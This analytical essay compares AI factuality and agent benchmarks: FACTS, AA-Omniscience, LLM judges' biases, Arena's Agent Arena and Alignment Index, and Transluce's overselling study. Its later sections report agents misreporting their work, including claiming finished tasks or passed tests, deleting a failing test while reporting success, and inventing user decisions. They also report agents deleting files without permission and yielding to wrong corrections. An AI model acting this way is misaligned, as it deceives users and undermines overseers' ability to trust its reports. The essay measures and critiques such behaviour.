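Each closed-book question asks for one short fact, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. The researchers started from questions that reflect what many users want to know and had Gemini 2.5 Pro find answers with a search tool. They kept only the questions that five open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) all got wrong without a search tool. Three annotators then checked each answer, and every answer had to appear on Wikipedia.

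Most of the search questions require several steps. One asks for the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos*. Every model uses the same search engine, so none benefits from a better one. For each question, three raters had to agree that the answer was correct, unique and unlikely to change within five years.

In the grounding part, a model receives a document of up to 32,000 tokens (roughly 24,000 words) and must write a long answer based only on that document. An answer fails if it contains even one unsupported claim. The judges also fail answers that say too little, such as a reply to a question about falling revenue that mentions only "challenges". On Arena's factuality ranking, voters are supposed to penalize such evasion.

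The overall FACTS Score is the plain average of the four parts. For Gemini 3 Pro, it was (69.0 + 46.1 + 76.4 + 83.8)/4 = 68.8.

Google published some of the questions and kept the rest private. Kaggle, a data science site that Google owns, runs the tests. The score for each part is the average of the scores on the public and private sets, so memorising the public questions can still raise it. A model that could answer 60% of the questions without memorisation but had memorised the whole public set would score 80%. A large gap between its public and private scores would reveal this, but the launch tables give only the combined figures.

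### Google's models on Google's test

At launch, Gemini 3 Pro came first with 68.8, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro with 62.1 and GPT-5 with 61.8. Grok 4 scored 53.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 51.3. Their developers have since released better models, and the leaderboard accepts new entries, so the launch order doesn't show which model is most factual now.

Google designed the test, chose the judges and had the highest score in every part. This doesn't prove bias, and some choices worked against Google's own models. For example, the researchers dropped every search question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. They also regraded the closed-book answers with a panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Grok 4, and the ranking stayed the same.

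The grounding part gives more cause for doubt because its two judges, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5, came second and third on it, although Flash was only eighth overall. An earlier version had three judges, including one from Anthropic. Cheng and colleagues use two judges to limit any one model's bias towards its own answers, and they chose both for their agreement with human ratings. The judges' high ranks could also reflect real skill at the task. Regrading the same answers with judges from other developers would help show whether bias raised their scores.

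These judges also make many mistakes. The researchers tested them on 320 answers that people had already rated. The published rates imply that people found 68 answers ungrounded, and that Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 33 of them (49%) and GPT-5 caught 46 (68%). Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly rejected 17% of the grounded answers, and GPT-5 wrongly rejected 27%. A judge that approved every answer would have been right 79% of the time, more often than either model, but would have caught none of the ungrounded answers.

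These are the judges' equivalent of the detection rate d, and they are far higher than the 10% assumed for voters in the toy model. The judges' errors still make the models harder to rank. If the same error rates applied to every model, a true difference of ten percentage points between two models would appear as less than four, even with more questions.

### Rewarding or penalizing a guess

Scoring against a fixed answer key stops rewarding models for polish but can still reward them for guessing when they don't know the answer. FACTS ranks models by accuracy alone, so a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. A model therefore never lowers its score by guessing, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. They also report how often each model declined to answer and how accurate it was when it did answer, but these figures do not affect the FACTS Score.

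Penalizing wrong answers can reverse a ranking based on accuracy. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and an abstention scores 0. On 100 questions, a model with 60 right and 40 wrong scores 20, while a model with 50 right, 5 wrong and 45 abstentions scores 45. The first model has the higher accuracy, 60% to 50%.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, use this rule for a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. They work for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Their Omniscience Index is

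100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a),

where c is the number of correct answers, p partially correct, i incorrect and a abstentions. A partially correct answer earns nothing, just like an abstention. The models have no web access, and their instructions are to answer only if confident.

The size of the penalty determines how sure a model should be before it answers. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses k points, a model with a probability q of being right earns q − k(1 − q) on average by answering. This is positive only when q is greater than k/(1 + k). With no penalty, any guess is worth making. With k = 1, as in the Omniscience Index, a model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. A designer who wanted models to answer only when they were at least 90% sure would need a penalty of 9.

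At launch, GPT-5 at its "high" setting got 39% of the questions right, a share that only Grok 4 matched. But it gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest, or about 49% of all questions, for an index of about −10. Claude Opus 4.1 got only 36% right but about 31% wrong, and led with an index of 4.8. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, with 16% right, scored higher than GPT-5, at about −6, because it guessed much less.

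The same arithmetic can be applied to the closed-book part of FACTS, using its published rates.

| Model | Right | Declined | Wrong | Score if a wrong answer cost 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 1.4% | 22.2% | 54 |
| o3 | 57.0% | 1.9% | 41.1% | 16 |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 13.3% | 31.0% | 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.6% | 5.1% | 64.3% | −34 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.6% | 16.4% | 0 |

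Gemini 3 Pro ranks first under either rule, but o3 and GPT-5 swap places, as do Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini. The models might have declined to answer more often if the test had mentioned a penalty, so the last column shows only how the answers they gave would score under that rule.

FACTS also reports an F1 score, which combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on attempted ones. It discourages only wild guesses, because a guess raises a model's F1 score when its chance of being right is more than half the current score. For example, a model with an F1 of 60% gains by answering whenever it is more than 30% sure.

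Penalties also have a weakness, because they can reward a model for refusing to answer. A model that refused every question would score 0 on the Omniscience Index, which would have ranked it fourth among the 36 models at launch. Jackson and colleagues point this out, and add that no model came close to refusing everything. The lowest attempt rate was 42%.

Both rules score a confident wrong answer the same as a hesitant one. AA-Omniscience counts a question as "not attempted" only if the model gives no answer, so "probably 1949, but I'm not sure" counts as a full attempt. This removes the advantage of a confident tone, but it also gives no credit for admitting uncertainty, which a user would find valuable.

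### Judges' taste for their own answers

LLM judges have biases too, including a preference for their own answers, which Arena reported in September 2026. If voters picked a model's answers in 40% of its battles, and the model acting as judge picked them 70% more often than voters did, it would pick them in 68%.

Voters also choose false answers, so the difference does not show that the judge is wrong each time. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) instead compared judges with one another. Eight models each ranked eight answers to medical questions, including their own. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. Every judge showed this bias, including some whose answers were among the weakest. Knowing which model wrote which answer did not explain it.

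Some of this preference may be justified. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* (2025) found that stronger models favoured their own answers more, but mostly because those answers were objectively better. Harmful self-preference, in which a judge favours its own wrong answer, persisted where models performed poorly. Stronger models gave fewer wrong answers, but when they were wrong, they were more likely to favour their own error. Having the judge reason at length before its verdict reduced harmful self-preference.

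*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) offers a simpler explanation for much of the apparent self-preference: a judge that got a question wrong is also likely to misjudge other models' answers to it. The researchers compared how often judges voted for their own wrong answers and for another model's. Over 37,448 queries, only 51% of the original findings of self-preference remained statistically significant. The rest may have come from judges struggling with hard questions, which a reference answer makes easier to judge.

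### Judges' taste for length and lists

Formatting sways judges at least as clearly as it sways voters. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik tested five models and found that their style bias mostly favoured formatted text over plain prose. This bias ranged from 0.10 to 0.76, where zero means no bias, while bias over the order of the answers never exceeded 0.04.

Among the judges, two Gemini models and a Llama model preferred longer answers, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly towards shorter ones. When one answer was cut off and the other was complete, all five usually chose the complete one, so they were not judging by length alone.

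Researchers from Microsoft and Yonsei University found in a preprint that presentation alone can change an AI judge's verdict. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*, GPT-4o reversed its choice in 39.4% of cases after the researchers rewrote answers as comprehensive lists. In separate tests, changing an answer's length reversed the choice 36.6% of the time. Some rewrites may have made an answer clearer, but a list format should hardly ever change a judgment of factual correctness.

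Google gives similar warnings about LLM judges, although FACTS depends on them. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, summarises the company's guidance that these judges can favour longer answers, give too much weight to grammar and formatting, miss incorrect answers and give related models higher scores.

### Why a reference answer helps

These biases are most harmful when a judge has to decide which of two answers is better. The judge must then determine on its own what is true, and if it can't, it has little else to base its decision on besides features such as length and layout. It may also weigh style, since a clearer answer is better in one sense.

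A judge with a reference answer has a much narrower task. In one AA-Omniscience question, the model must give the heating value of a type of coke to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. The grader marks "24.8" correct, "25" partially correct and "28.0 million Btu per short ton" incorrect. It does not need to know anything about coke to do this, and a long, confident explanation would not make 28.0 correct. In the toy model, d is close to 100% for answers like this, so the size of s hardly matters.

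Grading can still go wrong, for example when a long answer mentions both the right figure and a wrong one, or gives a person's stage name where the reference has the legal name. FACTS lets its closed-book grader mark an answer "unknown" when it can't tell whether the answer matches the reference, and averages three grades for each answer.

The reference can also leave out things that the answer includes. On the image questions, the judge has to check everything the model wrote for contradictions, including details the annotators never listed. Measured against human verdicts, the judge found 78% of the answers with contradictions, but only 63% of the answers it flagged had one. Longer answers give the judge more chances to raise a false alarm, so its errors may count against them here.

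The grounding judges have the most freedom, because they compare each answer with a whole document instead of a short reference answer. They must decide whether each claim follows from the text and whether the answer is complete enough to be useful. These judges missed between a third and a half of the ungrounded answers. Fluent wording could make an unsupported inference look sound, but Cheng and colleagues did not test whether style contributed to the misses. They could test this by rewriting the same answers in plain and polished versions and counting how often the verdict changes.

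### AutoEval and predicted votes

Arena can also score a model before people have voted on it, but the score still reflects voters' preferences. AutoEval, which Arena launched on 30 July 2026, predicts how people would vote on a new model. Arena trained a reward model, a language model that gives each answer a single number, on millions of its past votes. AutoEval takes a prompt from a real battle, has the new model answer it, and compares the reward model's numbers for that answer and a rival's. It converts the difference into a probability that the new model would win, and Arena combines these predicted votes with real votes on other models to calculate a score.

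Scoring a model with Arena's reward model takes less than an hour, whereas collecting votes takes days. Arena labels the result "AutoEval" and updates it when enough people have voted. In its own test, Arena trained the reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and scored models released later. The rank correlation with scores from real votes was above 0.98. For pairs of models more than 10 points apart, AutoEval ranked the better-scoring one higher over 90% of the time.

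As with Arena-Hard-Auto, agreement with votes does not show that AutoEval can recognise a true answer. If voters choose a polished false answer 63% of the time, a model that imitates them perfectly will give it a 63% chance of winning. AutoEval may also make its own mistakes if it has learned a shortcut, such as rewarding a layout that often went with good answers.

A high correlation can hide such shortcuts. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that three of four LLM judges were biased towards longer answers and the fourth was not, and warns that choosing a judge only by its agreement with people can hide such differences. Arena could use planted errors to test AutoEval as well as its voters.

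### How little of real use has a settled answer

Without voters, FACTS can only score answers to questions that have an answer key, so it can't score a poem, an apology or advice about changing jobs. Even on Search Arena, only about a fifth of prompts were factual lookups.

The rules for writing questions narrow the range further. The closed-book questions need one short answer that will not change, which excludes most current events. The people who wrote the grounding prompts avoided tasks that require creativity, expert knowledge, mathematics or logical reasoning, as well as questions about an author's tone or intent. Cheng and colleagues also note that FACTS does not cover video or fast-changing information.

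FACTS gives little information about sycophancy either. Its short questions have factual answers and include no opinion for the model to endorse. A model could score well on them and still side with a user who was wrong in a quarrel.

The scores also don't measure how often a model is wrong in ordinary use. Gemini 3 Pro missed nearly a quarter of the closed-book questions, but Google had selected those questions because other models failed on them. On everyday prompts in Arena's text battles, 87% of models' claims were true.

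The questions also take a lot of work to prepare. Three people checked each of the 3,988 closed-book and search questions in FACTS, which comes to nearly 12,000 checks, not counting those on rejected questions. AA-Omniscience reduces this work by having an AI agent write and filter the questions, with people only reviewing the results. Once the questions are ready, testing a new model on either benchmark takes computing time but no voters, so this design is much cheaper to keep running than a panel of experts.

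## Agent Arena: scoring what agents did and what they claimed

FACTS needs questions with an answer key, but most tasks people give AI agents don't have one. An agent runs commands, edits files and searches the web, then reports what it did. That report can be pleasing but wrong. For example, an agent asked to fix a payroll program may report that the bug is fixed and all tests pass when it never ran a test.

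In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks working with agents and trying to make them fail. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. Arena looked at requests with several explicit parts and found that agents covered every part 58% of the time, left a part incomplete 34% of the time and silently dropped one 8% of the time. Arena calls presenting unfinished work as finished "bluffing".

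Users can easily miss this, because an average session on Arena involves about 16 tool calls (commands, searches and file operations) and few people will read them all. But the log of these calls contains evidence that an ordinary chat answer lacks. If it contains no test command, the claim that the tests passed is unfounded, and a checker can tell that without knowing anything about payroll.

### Random assignment instead of battles

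Arena launched the Agent Arena leaderboard on 4 June 2026. The user gives a job to one agent, with no rival answer for comparison. Arena randomly chooses the model that runs the agent and does not reveal its name, even after the user gives feedback. It then records several outcomes of the session, which it calls signals, and compares each model's average outcome with the average for the whole pool.

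Random assignment makes the comparison fair by giving every model a similar mix of jobs and users. If users picked their own models, programmers with difficult jobs might favour one model and people with simple questions another, and the first model would look worse than it is.

For each signal, Arena estimates

score of model A = weighted average outcome in A's sessions − weighted average outcome in all sessions.

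The weights correct for some models receiving more traffic than others. A session's weight is the chance its model would have had of being selected if all models were equally likely, divided by its actual chance. Recent sessions also count for more.

Suppose Arena has three models and sends half of 1,000 sessions to model A because it is new. The only signal is whether the user approves the result.

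| Model | Chance of assignment | Sessions | Approved | Approval rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 500 | 350 | 70% | +10 points |
| B | 25% | 250 | 150 | 60% | 0 |
| C | 25% | 250 | 125 | 50% | −10 points |

Users approved 62.5% of all sessions, but A's sessions raise that figure. Arena would give each of A's sessions a weight of 0.67 and each of the others 1.33, which lowers the average to 60%, so A scores +10 instead of +7.5. If a fourth model with an approval rate of 80% joined, the average would rise to 65% and A's score would fall to +5, even though A's own approval rate had not changed.

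This method needs many sessions. Arena (2026) listed 1,793,983 sessions and 49 models on 13 August. If the sessions were spread evenly, each model would have about 36,600, enough for a margin of error of about half a percentage point on a yes-or-no signal.

Even with random assignment, an agent can score higher by hiding its failures. Suppose two agents each succeed in 60 sessions out of 100, and the users in those 60 sessions all click "approve". The first agent's failures are obvious, and 30 of the 40 users it fails click "disapprove". The second agent hides its failures well, so only 10 do. If sessions without a click are excluded, the first agent has an approval rate of 67% and the second 86%.

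Arena may also switch to another model partway through a session when a response is likely to fail and leave the session unusable, according to its help page. The page does not explain which model such a session counts for. If Arena leaves these sessions out, unreliable models will look better than they are.

### Three signals from users and two from the computer

At launch, Arena computed a separate ranking for each of five signals and averaged them.

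| Signal | What counts in the agent's favour | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last click on the task is "approve" | User |
| Praise versus complaint | The user's messages contain more explicit praise than complaint | User |
| Steerability | The user accepts the agent's fix after correcting it | User |
| Bash recovery | The agent needs few further commands to get past an error it caused | Computer |
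| Tool hallucination | The agent never calls a tool that does not exist | Computer |

(Bash is a common program for typing commands to a computer.)

Like any vote, the user signals can only reflect failures that users notice. Suppose two agents each fail at 5% of their tasks. One admits its failures and loses the users' approval. The other reports success, and only one user in five notices the failure (d = 20%). The second agent then wins approval on 4% of its tasks despite failing them. If the deceived users also thank it, it gains 4 points on praise as well. Averaged over five signals, these gains add an undeserved 1.6 points to its score. That is more than the 1.2 points by which GPT 5.5 (High), at 10.7%, led the next model in Arena's launch ranking.

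Agent users may notice more faults than chat voters do, because they intend to use what they asked for. A person who downloads a spreadsheet and finds an empty column will complain. But, as with websites, rarer faults may appear only in later use, and Arena cannot record the user's reaction to them unless the user comes back.

Steerability can also reward sycophancy. If a user "corrects" a formula that was right, an agent that breaks it as instructed passes if the user says "thanks", while one that explains why the formula was right risks failing. Arena found that corrected agents sounded firm 26% of the time, but declined to make the change only 2.7% of the time and argued that the user was wrong only 1.4% of the time. Most corrections are presumably justified, so these figures don't show how often agents gave in when they shouldn't have.

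The two computer signals are harder to influence with a pleasing report, because its tone doesn't affect whether a command fails or a tool exists. But they measure competence with tools, and commands that run without errors can still produce the wrong result. They also do little about the payroll case, because an agent that never runs the tests never gets an error from them.

### From five signals to four

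Arena has since revised the scoring several times. It explains two of the changes in detail in its changelog, and each corrected a rule that had rewarded the wrong thing.

The old steerability score was based only on what happened after a correction, so a model that made many mistakes had many chances to pass, while one that was right the first time got no credit. Since 30 September, Arena has judged every turn it can, and repeated corrections weigh more heavily than a single correction that the agent resolves immediately.

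The old bash score had a similar flaw, as it covered only sessions in which something had gone wrong. Its simple rules also counted some correct tests as errors, probably because a test that finds a fault ends with an error code. An agent could lose points for testing its work. On 12 October Arena replaced these rules with an LLM judge that considers what each command was for and why it failed. The score, now called bash reliability, counts failures per command.

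The 18 November update left four equally weighted signals: task completion (the new name for confirmed success), praise versus complaint, steerability and bash reliability. Tool hallucination is no longer included. Arena had said at launch that it would retire signals that stopped being relevant, and perhaps leading models now rarely invent tools.

Users' reactions now make up 75% of the score, up from 60%. The agent that hid its failures in the example above would gain 2 points instead of 1.6. The other 25% depends on a language model's reading of the commands, so it can't be measured in sessions without any. Only 41% of sessions used bash in the week Arena analysed for the launch.

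Arena now shows separate indexes for general work, coding and chat, scored in points that resemble Elo ratings. Because each user sees only one agent, a gap in points does not correspond to a share of battles won the way it does on the text leaderboard.

| Model | Coding index, 22 November 2026 | Task completion alone | Median cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1487 | 1338 | $33.11 |
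| Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) | 1380 | 1334 | $8.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Max) | 1329 | 1346 | $8.38 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh), preliminary | 1327 | 1303 | $4.55 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (Max) | 1313 | 1277 | $5.53 |

Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) covers 1,064,228 sessions and 69 models. Fable 5.2 leads it by 107 points, but on task completion it is 8 points behind Sonnet 5.5 and almost level with Opus 5.5, so its lead must come from the other three signals. It may make fewer mistakes, which would show up as fewer corrections and failed commands, or users may simply thank it more. Readers concerned about pleasing but wrong reports would want to check the rankings for the individual signals to see which it is before relying on the index.

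### The Alignment Index

None of the four signals checks whether the agent's report is true. Arena introduced a separate ranking for that on 8 October 2026, the Arena Alignment Index, which looks for three kinds of failure in real sessions. Arena defines them as follows:

- Unauthorised action is acting beyond the user's request or permissions.
- False attribution is attributing something to the user that contradicts the evidence.
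- Deceptive completion is claiming that a task is complete when it is not.

In the payroll case, "all tests pass" would be a deceptive completion if testing was part of the job. Deleting last year's records to make the program run would be an unauthorised action. If the agent then wrote "as you asked, I removed the old records", that would be a false attribution.

As in Arena's factuality ranking, a false report can therefore lose points even if the user was delighted with it.

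The index compared 27 models over 90,000 sessions. According to Arena's summary, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest scorers, and newer generations of models did better than older ones. But even leading models deleted files without permission and claimed to have run checks they never ran.

The 90,000 sessions average out to about 3,300 per model. If a model fails in 2% of its sessions, the margin of error is about half a percentage point either way, and two such models would have to differ by about 0.7 points for the gap to be clearly more than chance. The index can therefore separate careless models from careful ones, but it probably can't rank the careful ones reliably.

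Mistaken flags are a bigger worry than chance. Only a language model can read that many transcripts at a reasonable price, and the help page gives definitions but no error rate. Suppose that 200 out of 10,000 sessions contain a deceptive completion, and that a detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 3% of the rest. It will flag 190 sessions correctly and 294 wrongly, so about 60% of its flags will be false. When failures are rare, a detector needs a very low false-positive rate for most of its flags to be correct.

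The detector may also raise more false alarms for some models than for others. An agent that ends with a long list of what it did makes more claims that could be wrongly flagged than one that writes "Done." A blind human audit, like one that would test the factuality ranking, could measure the false alarm rate for each developer's models.

Arena could also use the index to measure d for agents, which nobody has done, because it already records which sessions ended with the user's approval. If users approved 80% of the tasks in which reviewers had confirmed a deceptive completion, d would be about 20%. The same count would show how much the main ranking overrates models that overstate what they did.

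The two rankings are separate for now. A model that deceives its users loses points on the main index only if those users notice, so readers who look only at that index will not see the deception that users missed.

### Overselling in real coding sessions

An independent study gives some idea of how common false reports are and how hard they are to detect. Transluce, a research organisation that makes software for analysing agents' transcripts, examined about 8,600 real coding sessions, some from its own staff's work and the rest from SWE-chat, a public dataset. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) counted how often agents "oversold" their work, meaning they made it appear more complete or better verified than the transcript supported.

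In one session, an agent had to convert a set of tests to a new format. It deleted a failing test it had not managed to convert, noted the deletion in its private reasoning, and told the user, with a green tick, that the tests were converted. In another session, an agent tried to ask the user about design choices, but a faulty tool returned sixteen empty answers. The agent invented an answer each time and saved them all as the user's decisions. Arena would presumably call that a false attribution.

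Zhang put more work into avoiding false alarms than into catching every case. A language model judged each transcript using detailed rules, which the team revised after reading flagged sessions and comparing the results with a small hand-labelled set. A case was severe only if the conduct was flagrant or the consequences were serious, such as unreviewed code going live. Whenever the judge called a case severe, a model from a different developer argued against the verdict and decided whether to overturn it.

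| Source of sessions | Sessions judged | Severe overselling | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 4,788 | 1.8% | 86 |
| Transluce's own work | 3,627 | 0.1% | 4 |

The true rate of overselling is probably higher than these figures, which leave out milder cases. The second model also re-examined only sessions the first had flagged, so it could remove false alarms but not find missed cases. Zhang also notes that lies of omission are hard to catch because the judge must search the whole transcript for something that isn't there. Arena's 8% for silently dropped parts is not comparable, because it covers only requests with several parts and counts omissions of any severity.

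The two sources differ by a factor of almost twenty. The agents, jobs and instructions all differed between them, and the post does not separate their effects. Zhang warns against comparing models for the same reason, because each worked on a different, non-random set of sessions. Arena assigns models at random, so it can attribute a difference in overselling to the model, provided the detector treats all models alike. However, random assignment does not ensure that Arena's rates hold for users elsewhere.

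### Votes and correctness in Computer Agent Arena

Users may judge agents well enough without this kind of scoring. The best evidence is *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the University of Hong Kong that kept the battle format. A user set a task, such as posting a file to a workplace chat, and two unnamed agents attempted it on identical virtual computers. The user then watched recordings of both, marked each as correct or not, and voted.

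The researchers kept 2,201 of 3,418 votes on 12 agents. Of the 1,058 users, 821 were paid crowd workers. The agents are now old, and even the best completed only about half the tasks.

| Agent | Rating | Marked correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1167 | 52.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1140 | 52.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 1092 | 49.9% |
| Operator | 1064 | 37.4% |
| CoAct-1 | 1043 | 41.8% |
| GPT-5 | 1002 | 34.3% |
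| GPT-4.1 | 837 | 8.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 829 | 11.8% |

Across all 12 agents, the rank correlation between rating and correctness is about 0.96, and Wang and colleagues conclude that votes depend mainly on correctness. In chat, Arena found only a weak correlation between votes and factual accuracy.

The main objection is that the same person judged correctness and cast the vote. A user fooled by an agent would mark its work correct and also vote for it, so the correlation shows that people prefer work they believe is correct. Three other people also labelled 100 of the recordings. Agreement on correctness was fairly strong (0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), which makes careless labelling unlikely, but all three could miss a well-hidden fault.

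The setting also made errors easy to see. Users watched the agent click through the task and could easily tell if, for example, a file never reached the chat channel. The correlation would probably be lower on Agent Arena, where people often hand over a whole job and then look at the result.

Even in this favourable setting, correctness did not fully explain the ratings. Claude Sonnet 4 and UI-TARS-1.5 were correct almost equally often, yet their ratings were 75 points apart, too much to be chance with more than 400 votes each. By the formula used earlier for expert prompts, a gap of 2 percentage points in accuracy would account for about 7 of those points. Wang and colleagues found that users also rewarded agents for correcting their own mistakes and for interacting with the user, even when the agents completed a similar share of tasks. Some of this behaviour is useful, since a good question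 can prevent wasted time, but an agent could also learn to seem thoughtful and responsive without getting more done.

### One platform and a large computing bill

All of Agent Arena's sessions come from people using Arena's Agent Mode, with Arena's tools and instructions. In the week analysed for the launch, writing code made up 17.5% of 160,480 tasks, research 10.8%, planning 10.6% and image or video work 10.2%. These are real tasks, and they cover a wider range than websites or short factual questions. But a company that runs the same model in its own software, with its own rules and reviewers, may see quite different behaviour, as the gap between Transluce's two sources suggests.

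Since 27 October, users have been able to connect Gmail, Google Drive and other services. An agent that exceeds its permissions can now send a message as well as delete a file in a temporary workspace. This should make the Alignment Index more informative about serious failures, but scores from before and after the change may not be comparable.

Arena collects the feedback for free, but running the agents is expensive. At the November median of $33.11 per task, 10,000 coding tasks with Claude Fable 5.2 would cost about $330,000 at list prices, not including the cost of having a model read the transcripts. Some models cost far less, such as GPT-6.1 Terra (Medium) at $0.22 per task.

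Arena also sets the rules by which it measures a product of its own. In October it released a new version of Max, a service that passes each job to a suitable model, and advertised it as matching the best models on Agent Arena at 37% lower cost. Arena had changed two of the signals in the two weeks before that release. The changelog gives sensible reasons for both changes, and nothing suggests that Arena made them to favour Max. An outside team with access to a sample of transcripts could recompute the signals and test whether the ranking holds.
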